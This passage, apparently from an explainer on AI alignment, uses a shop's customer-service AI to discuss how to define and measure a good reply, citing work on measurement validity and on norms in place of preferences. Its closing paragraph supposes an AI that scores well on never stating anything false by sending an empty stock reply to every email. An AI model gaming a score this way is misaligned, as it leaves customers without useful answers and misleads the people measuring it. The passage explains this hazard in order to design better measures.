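
The shop still has to say what it wants from a reply. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a method from the social sciences for doing this, with four levels. For the shop they might be:

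1. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a good reply.
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, such as a reply that answers the question, agrees with the order records and promises nothing that the shop's policy excludes.
3. The *measurement instruments* are the guidelines, the staff who compare drafts, and the reward model.
4. The *measurements* are the recorded choices and scores.

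Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third, which makes it hard to know what they have measured. Their example is text that demeans social groups, which they define by patterns that people can count, such as comparing a group to animals. People can then find gaps in the list of patterns without understanding the software. A colleague might notice that it omits common slurs, and disabled people might point out that it omits calling them "inspirational".

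Separating the levels also makes faults easier to repair. Suppose the trained AI promises too many refunds. If the definition doesn't cover refunds, the shop should consult its lawyers and customers and rewrite it. If the definition excludes false promises but the staff overlooked them, the staff need clearer instructions or more time.

Wallach and colleagues wrote about evaluating AI systems, and their method has no separate step for optimization. But they say that researchers must check validity again whenever they use a measure in a new context. Training keeps creating new contexts by changing what the AI writes. They also admit that nobody can say exactly how much validity is enough, only that more serious uses require stronger evidence.

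### Norms in place of preferences

A more radical answer is to stop treating preference as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people value. They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms.

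A customer who wants a refund they aren't owed can still accept that the shop shouldn't refund everyone who asks. The shop then has to reach an agreement with its customers, which may be difficult but doesn't require measuring what they really prefer.

A written constitution like Claude's is an attempt to state such norms, though a company that writes its own constitution has not negotiated it with everyone it affects. *Teaching Claude Why* gives some evidence that training on such a document can improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike those the document describes.

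Norms need words such as "honest" and "harmless", and people can disagree about these too. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop's warranty covers a cracked screen. The reply says that it doesn't and offers a repair for £80, but leaves out that the manufacturer would repair the screen for free. Every sentence is true, so some people would call the reply honest, but others would call it deceptive. "Harmless" is even harder, as OpenAI's researchers found when they asked InstructGPT's contractors to judge it.

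So the problem of definition does return, but the shop can deal with it one hard case at a time. It can add a rule that replies must mention any free repair the staff know about, and leave the rest of "honest" undefined until another hard case comes up. Courts have long applied phrases such as "reasonable care" in this way. Many cases aren't hard. Someone who thinks the £80 reply was honest and someone who thinks it was deceptive can still agree that inventing a delivery date would be dishonest, and the shop can check the order records to see whether the AI did so.

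Replacing preferences with norms still doesn't make the scores safe to optimise. An AI scored on never stating anything false could score well by answering every email with "Thank you for your message." The shop would have to add a norm that replies should be useful, and then find a way to measure usefulness.
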